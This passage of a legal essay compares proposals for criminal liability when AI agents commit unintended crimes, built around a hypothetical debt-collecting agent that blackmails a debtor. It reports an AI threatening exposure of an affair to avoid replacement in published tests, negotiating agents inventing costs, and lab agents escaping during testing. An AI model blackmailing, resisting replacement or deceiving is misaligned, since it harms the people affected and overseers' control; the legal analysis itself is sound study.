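Krook's remedies deal with agents that recruit people. Other scholars and some legislators have proposed rules for any act that an agent's instructions did not specify. They disagree about whether a court should convict the person who gave the agent its goal, the company that profits, the developer, or the agent itself.

### The debt and the dating profile

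Suppose a firm in Bristol sells kitchen equipment to restaurants on credit. Its credit manager rents an AI agent from a developer and tells it to collect the overdue invoices. One restaurateur owes £4,800 and ignores three polite reminders. The agent looks for another way to reach him and finds his phone number on a dating site for married people. It messages him that his wife will receive a link to his dating profile unless he pays by Friday. He pays, then goes to the police. The manager first hears of the threat when a detective phones her.

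A human collector who sent that message would be guilty of blackmail, which in England means making an unwarranted demand with menaces in order to gain something or cause a loss. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. The debt is genuine, but the threat would be excused only if the collector believed that menaces were a proper way to back up the demand, and hardly anyone believes it is proper to threaten to tell a man's wife.

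An English court would acquit the manager, because her aim of recovering the firm's money was lawful and she neither ordered the threat nor knew of it. It would also acquit the firm, because there is nobody whose guilt the court could attribute to it. The restaurateur would be better protected if he had bought a cooker for his own home, because English consumer law makes aggressive commercial practices an offence without proof of intention, subject to the same defence as running a pyramid scheme.

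### An instrument or a partner in crime

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models that later writers have mostly built on or argued with:

- Perpetration via another: the AI system is an innocent agent, and the person who used or programmed it for the crime is the perpetrator.
- Natural-probable-consequence liability: a user or programmer answers for an offence they did not plan if they should have foreseen it.
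- Direct liability: the AI system is itself the offender.

Under perpetration via another, the manager would be guilty if she had told the agent to threaten the man's marriage, whichever website it searched. The doctrine's main attraction is that it needs no new legislation. But Abbott and Sarch (2019) point out in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* that the person behind an innocent agent must intend the prohibited result, or at least know that the agent will bring it about. The manager neither intended the threat nor knew that the agent would make it.

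Hallevy proposes natural-probable-consequence liability for cases where an AI commits an offense that nobody told it to commit. In his example, an autopilot has instructions to protect its mission. When the human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, the autopilot treats this as a threat to the mission and kills him. Hallevy asks whether the programmers should have foreseen that it might kill someone.

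Someone who was merely careless is guilty only of an offence that requires no more than negligence. Some homicide offences meet that description, but there is no offence of negligent blackmail, so a careless credit manager is guilty of nothing. Hallevy is much stricter with people who use an AI system to commit one crime when it then commits another. Suppose the manager had told the agent to send the restaurateur a forged court summons, and the agent added the threat about his wife. Hallevy would convict her of blackmail as well, as if she had intended it, provided the threat was foreseeable.

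Some American courts have treated people who enlist human helpers this way. In 1986, a California appeals court upheld the murder conviction of a man named Luparello, who had asked friends to find out "at any cost" where his former lover had gone. The friends shot dead a man they had gone to question, although Luparello had not asked for a killing. California's legislature ended murder convictions on this basis in 2018.

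English law had a related rule for accomplices until *R v Jogee* (2016). Ameen Jogee had come to the door of a house with a bottle, urging on his friend Mohammed Hirsi, who stabbed a man to death inside. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jogee of murder if he had realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court held that this rule had been wrong since the 1980s, because an accomplice must have intention, and foresight is only evidence of it. A second jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter.

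*Jogee* is a serious obstacle to Hallevy's stricter rule. Even if the manager had foreseen the threat when she ordered the forged summons, an English court following *Jogee* would acquit her of blackmail unless she meant the agent to resort to threats. Hallevy would convict her even if she had not foreseen the threat, as long as a reasonable person would have.

A defender of Hallevy could answer that *Jogee* concerned someone who helped a guilty adult, whereas an agent's operator is not helping another guilty person. The Supreme Court was also troubled that the old rule could convict a helper of murder on less fault than it required of the killer, and that comparison cannot be made when there is no human killer. This is a fair reason to treat the operator as a perpetrator instead of an accomplice, but the prosecution would still have to prove intention, because blackmail requires it of the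 perpetrator too.

Abbott and Sarch find Hallevy's label of natural and probable consequences odd because the American doctrine of that name normally applies to someone who has already intentionally helped another person's crime. They would instead use constructive liability, under which a person who commits one crime is also liable for a worse result that they did not intend. In many American states, for example, a burglar who frightens a householder into a fatal heart attack can be guilty of murder. Abbott and Sarch suggest a new offence called Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI. Their example is a gang that uses AI to steal currency and unexpectedly shuts down an electrical grid.

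The forged summons could trigger such an offence. Convicting the manager would be fair if the further harm was of a kind that the original crime usually risks, a limit that Abbott and Sarch take from the legal philosopher Andrew Simester. A campaign of forged legal threats risks worse intimidation, just as burglary risks harm to occupants, so the manager would have little ground to object. The idea has some precedent in English law, where a person can be guilty of manslaughter for a death that resulted from another crime they intended. But the rule would not cover a manager who only asked for the invoices to be collected, because she committed no original crime.

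### Control and permitted risk

Some scholars in the German and Greek traditions look at who could have prevented the harm. Kızılırmak, for example, makes control central to liability. Sachoulidou, in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, endorses the Greek scholar Maria Kaiafa-Gbandi's view that a person who takes on supervising an AI system should not escape liability merely because its behaviour was unpredictable. This holds only if the law imposed a duty to step in and the supervisor had "actual meaningful control over subsequent events".

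This approach focuses on the right people in the Bristol case. The manager could have limited the agent to approved letters or read each message before it went out. The developer could have blocked threats for all its customers at once. Attributing the agent's acts to those who could control it is also less arbitrary than attributing them to whoever typed the last instruction.

Its weakness is that control identifies a defendant but doesn't establish the fault that an offence requires. The manager may have been negligent, but there is no crime of negligently threatening somebody, for good reason. A clerk who mistypes an address and sends a man's secret to his wife has done real damage, but has not committed blackmail. Italy's parliament asked for liability to reflect effective control, but left its government to solve the same problem.

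Where negligence is enough for criminal liability, as it is when somebody dies, the doctrine of permissible risk limits that liability further. Societies allow cars and power stations although both will kill people, and nobody is guilty of a death that occurs despite proper care. Sachoulidou presents this as a gap in liability that the law deliberately accepts, provided that those responsible keep up with the state of the art. She adds that a manufacturer that can update its system after sale might have a duty to keep monitoring it.

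Suppose the firm's human collectors used to send an unlawful threat in one case out of 2,000, while the agent does so in one out of 20,000. If the firm handles 20,000 cases a year, the agent reduces the number of threatened customers from ten to one, the restaurateur. The firm can reasonably say it made its customers safer.

But permission covers only the risk that remains after proper care. If a simple filter could block every message that mentions a debtor's family, and the firm or developer left it out to save £20 a month, the comparison with human collectors would not justify the risk of sending such messages. Sachoulidou also warns that legislators are being asked to set the limit before the use of AI and its risks have become normal. People had decades of car accidents from which to learn what careful driving requires.

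### The agent as an employee

If a human collector had threatened the restaurateur, an American federal court could convict the firm even though its managers had forbidden threats. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' antitrust conviction after a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, threatened to take Hilton's business away from a supplier that had not contributed to an association promoting the city to visitors. His managers had told him not to take part in such pressure.

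The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would extend this rule to software. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) summarises his proposal as treating an AI system's conduct as a company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. The Bristol firm could switch the agent off and received the £4,800, so it meets both conditions. The best argument for the proposal is that a company shouldn't be able to escape a conviction by replacing a collector with a program that sends the same threat.

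But a human collector would also have a guilty mind, which the agent lacks. Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which is hard to do from one message. It would be much easier if the agent had threatened 60 customers, picking a secret for each, and the company had banked the money without asking why so many people were suddenly paying old debts. Slabe doubts that prosecutors could often establish such a pattern, because investigating how a leading AI system behaves is complicated and expensive.

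Slabe also objects that a rule of attribution ignores the company's precautions. A firm that tested the agent and read a sample of its letters every week would be as guilty as one that did neither. American prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it, so precautions would still count, but only at the prosecutor's discretion. A careful company may want more protection.

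The proposal would achieve very little in England. Slabe explains that under English law, a firm is generally guilty only if a senior manager committed the crime while acting within their authority. A junior collector's crime would not make the firm guilty, so neither would a crime by an agent with the same status. To convict the firm, a court would have to treat the agent as a senior manager, which is hard to imagine for software that chases invoices.

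### Recklessness at the launch

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what went on in somebody's head. Juries infer it from conduct, and courts convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes that require it. A court could therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether machines think. Under their proposal, the court would consider how much the system decides for itself, whether it persists in pursuing a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is.

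The debt-collecting agent chose its own method and kept going when the reminders failed. In a civil case, Gervais and Nay would readily attribute the threat to the firm. They would not do so in criminal law, because punishment requires someone who deserves blame. A prosecutor would have to show that a person knew of a serious and unjustified risk and launched the agent anyway.

They ran two experiments that bear on what such a person could expect. In one, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while the researchers made software unavailable, locked files and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all the obstacles were present at once, apparently because small repairs were useless and it had to find a new approach. In the other, two agents negotiated a software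 licence 100 times. They invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

A debtor who ignores reminders is also an obstacle, so these results make it harder for a manager to claim that she expected the agent to keep sending the same letter. They are weaker evidence that she should have expected blackmail, because bluffing about a budget is ordinary haggling and rebuilding a server harms nobody.

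Tests that Anthropic published in 2025 come much closer to the Bristol facts. Researchers gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, unlike the situation of an agent collecting invoices. Still, a developer that knew of these tests and sold a debt-collecting agent without checking for threats could not claim that nobody had foreseen the risk.

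One objection to Gervais and Nay is that treating a machine's conduct as intentional effectively makes the machine a person. They reply that attribution applies to one legal question at a time and leaves responsibility with human beings, whereas personhood would bring a whole set of rights and duties. That answer is convincing. The more practical difficulty is that even a plainly reckless manager would not be guilty of blackmail, which requires more than recklessness. Gervais and Nay would therefore need a new offence, and they recommend one for people who knowingly expose others to serious danger by deploying AI systems.

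### Intention in the logs

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method called operational agency, which uses how an AI system works as evidence of human fault. The goal built into the system stands in for intention, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safeguards for care. A graph then links the system to its developers, operators and users, with heavier lines for those who contributed more to the harm.

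The goal a person gives an AI agent can be evidence of that person's state of mind. Mukherjee and Chang would treat rewarding a system for getting round copyright protection as direct evidence of intention to infringe. They would treat an instruction to maximise user engagement at all costs as a sign of recklessness or negligence, because the harm is a foreseeable result and not the purpose. An instruction to collect overdue invoices is more innocent than either.

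The agent's records might be more damaging to the developer. Suppose its log records an 85 per cent chance that a warning about the man's wife will produce payment, and that the message probably breaks the developer's rules against threats. The agent sends it anyway, because nobody set the system to block messages flagged in this way. Mukherjee and Chang would not let the developer plead ignorance of a risk that its own system had recorded. The better the system predicts, the more they would expect the developer to act on its predictions.

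That is a good argument about negligence, and a court could use it against a company that sold a dangerous product. For blackmail, however, it would treat a log entry that nobody read as a guilty state of mind. A manager who deliberately switched off the alerts might be wilfully blind, but one who had too many alerts to read is not. The log is valuable as evidence of what somebody actually knew, but using it as a substitute for knowledge changes the offence.

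The method could also reward companies for building systems that record less. Mukherjee and Chang's third test partly addresses this, because a developer with no risk checks would have a weak case that it took care. They would also protect careful developers by finding nobody at fault if neither a reasonable inquiry nor the system's own predictions pointed to the harm.

The method's most useful feature in civil cases is that it divides responsibility between several parties, and Mukherjee and Chang's five worked examples come from tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust law. A civil court can order the developer to pay 70 per cent of the restaurateur's losses and the firm to pay 30 per cent. But a criminal jury has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and a 30 per cent share of fault is not enough to convict a defendant of blackmail.

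### A crime of not preventing harm

Slabe proposes asking whether the company took reasonable precautions, instead of looking for a guilty mind in or behind the agent. The proposal is modelled on a British offence under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

The new offence would require the prosecution to prove that:

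- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a level set by statute;
- the defendant had developed and deployed the system, which would include using it internally.

The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Because internal use counts, the offence would cover a laboratory whose agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did.

Abbott and Sarch make an argument about companies that supports this design. Large organisations can do serious harm through many small lapses, such as a missed warning or a badly chosen priority. Making each lapse a crime would be intrusive and punish people out of proportion to what they did. Judging the organisation's safeguards as a whole avoids both problems. Slabe would make the company prove its defence because it has the evidence about its own safeguards.

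Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, which would apply whatever precautions a company took, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. Slabe also thinks strict liability would deter useful work. Transporting nuclear waste has one narrow purpose, so discouraging some of it does little harm, but AI has many beneficial uses.

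Putting the burden of proof on the defendant is still a serious step in criminal law, and a "reasonable" standard can be hard to meet. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, of failing to prevent bribery, although the company had reported the bribes itself and argued that its controls suited a business of its size. A company can take an issue seriously and still fail to persuade a jury, so Slabe may be too optimistic in saying that a laboratory which takes safety seriously "would have little to worry about".

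Another difficulty is that the offence depends on harm rather than on an underlying crime. A pricing agent might lawfully cause a large loss by taking so many customers from a rival shop that the shop closes. A legislature would therefore have to define the relevant harms, perhaps as death, injury, break-ins and loss from deception or threats, which would bring back some of the legal classification that Slabe hoped to avoid.

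In the Bristol case, £4,800 and one man's fright would probably fall below the threshold. If the threshold were low enough to cover them, the developer would have to prove its precautions because it built the agent and released it to the public, although it had never heard of the restaurateur. The firm deployed the agent but did not develop it, so on Slabe's wording it could not be guilty, even if its manager had never read any of the messages. The AI Agent Accountability Act avoids this odd result by covering operators and developers separately, and Florida's proposed offence would need a definition of "practical control" to settle the matter.

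### Punishing the danger itself

Endangerment offences punish people for creating a risk even if no harm follows, as drink-driving laws do. Gervais and Nay discuss extending this approach to AI, as does Sachoulidou, whose example is releasing an AI system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the release caused a particular harm, which is often the hardest part when many companies and teams have worked on one system.

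If such an offence covered debt-collecting agents, the Bristol firm or the developer could be guilty from the day the agent started work without a filter. It wouldn't matter whether the threat to the restaurateur was foreseeable, or whether he ever received it.

Abbott and Sarch object to a broad version of the offence because, they write, if it were a crime to develop a system that could foreseeably cause some serious harm, most of the internet's early developers would probably be guilty. Sachoulidou also worries about criminalising too much and discouraging systems that learn. Supporters can reply that the offence should cover only specified dangers and missing safeguards, as Italy's new offence does for high-risk systems. But the narrower the offence, the less likely it is to cover an agent that writes to debtors. Italy's requires danger to life, safety or state security, so it would not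 cover harm to the restaurateur's marriage.

Drink-driving law works partly because a breath test produces a number. There is no comparable number for an AI agent, and under a rule against "insufficient safeguards", a company would have to guess what a court will later consider sufficient. Technical standards would help, but Sachoulidou notes that private companies take part in writing them and may prefer rules that keep costs down.

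It is also unclear whether national parliaments or the EU should act. National parliaments control most criminal law, but Sachoulidou points out that most EU countries do not produce AI systems and may lack the expertise. The EU can require countries to create offences only in limited cases, such as when it has already harmonised the rules in an area and needs criminal penalties to enforce them. She thinks such a requirement would be premature for most AI systems, with self-driving cars a possible exception.

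### No excuse that the AI acted alone

California has taken a simpler approach in civil law. Its AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. If a Californian restaurateur sued over the same threat, the firm could not use that defence.

AB 316 sensibly prevents a company from using an AI's autonomy as a defense in itself, but defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or someone else's share of the fault. The firm could therefore still argue that nobody could have expected an invoice-collecting program to search dating sites.

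A legislature could copy the rule into criminal law, but it would make hardly any difference in the Bristol case. The manager's defence to blackmail is that she did not intend a threat, not that the agent was autonomous. She could be convicted only if the legislature also stopped her from denying intention.

In 1996 the US Supreme Court let Montana bar juries from considering voluntary drunkenness when deciding whether a killer had the required state of mind. That precedent is a poor comparison for delegating work to an AI agent. The manager chose to delegate, as a drunk chooses to drink, but getting drunk is a well-known way to lose control of one's own conduct and serves no useful purpose, while delegating invoices is ordinary business. Unless the rule separately required carelessness, it would convict people for using a lawful product.

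### Punishing the agent

Under Hallevy's direct liability model, courts would convict the agent itself. He argues that the law has no reason to exempt an AI system that meets every requirement of an offence, and he sees "no substantive legal difference" between this and convicting a company. *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* presents all three of his models as possible within current criminal law.

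In 2015 Swiss police did something like arresting a program when they seized Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin every week on an online market. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities later returned the program and its purchases, except the drugs, to the artists.

Abbott and Sarch take seriously the idea of convicting the AI itself for what they call Hard AI Crimes, where no identifiable person has acted with criminal fault. In one of their examples, a university's shopping program learns from students' online discussions to buy radioactive material, and students die. The Bristol threat is a smaller case of the same kind. A conviction could publicly recognise that the restaurateur suffered a wrong and not just an accident. It could also deter developers and owners, who would not want to lose a valuable system.

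Abbott and Sarch also answer objections to punishing AI systems. One is that punishment may hurt a system's innocent owner. They reply that fines on companies already hurt innocent shareholders, and prison hurts prisoners' children. Another is that an AI system feels no pain, but they argue that punishment may only need to be the kind of treatment people normally consider unpleasant. They cite the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, who was punished even though he wanted to go to prison. If that argument fails, a court could convict the system without punishing it and pass the sentence on to a person who had accepted responsibility for it.

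Abbott and Sarch nevertheless conclude that the drawbacks are too great. Legislatures would have to invent AI versions of intention and the voluntary act, and courts would need experts to apply them. The systems would also need legal personality, which they fear would gradually lead to rights. Treating programs like human offenders might also encourage people to trust them too much. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with wider civil liability.

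Even if convicting the agent in the Bristol case were not a problem, sentencing it would be. The court could order the firm to delete the agent, but the firm could rent an identical one the next morning. Deleting the underlying model would punish thousands of other customers for one message. Gervais and Nay make the related point that AI systems can turn into "different" persons. Passing a fine on to whoever accepted responsibility makes sense, but the firm then pays for the agent's crime, and a legislature could require that without putting the software on trial.

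Giving AI legal personality would also give developers a way to avoid liability, which is one of the reasons against it that the Law Commission lists. Idaho and some other American states have already ruled it out, but their laws don't make the credit manager guilty, and nobody would be convicted of blackmail there or in England.

### Results in the Bristol case

The table assumes that the manager asked only for the overdue invoices and that nobody foresaw the threat.

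| Proposal | Fault required | Defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agent | Intention or knowledge | Manager | Not guilty |
| Natural and probable consequence | Negligence, or intention to commit a different crime | Manager | Not guilty; guilty of blackmail if she had ordered a forged summons and the threat was foreseeable |
| Constructive offence | Intention for the first crime, none for the further harm | Manager | Not guilty, because she committed no first crime |
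| Control and care | Negligence | Manager or developer | Not guilty, because no offence covers negligent threats |
| Agent as employee | The fault that blackmail requires, inferred from a pattern of conduct | Firm | Not guilty in England; possibly guilty under American rules if there were many threats |
| Reckless deployment | Awareness of a serious and unjustified risk | Whoever decided to launch or sell the agent | Not guilty, even under a new offence |
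| Operational agency | The fault that the offence requires, with the system's design and logs as evidence | Manager, firm or developer | Not guilty of blackmail; the logs could support a civil claim |
| Failure to prevent harm | None for the prosecution to prove, but reasonable precautions are a defence | Developer | Probably not guilty, because the harm is below the threshold |
| Endangerment offence | Depends on the statute | Firm or developer | Guilty only if the offence covers this kind of danger |
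| No excuse that the AI acted alone | None specified; the rule is civil | Firm or developer | No conviction, but possibly damages |
| Punishing the agent | An AI counterpart of intention | Agent | Guilty of blackmail, and the firm rents another |
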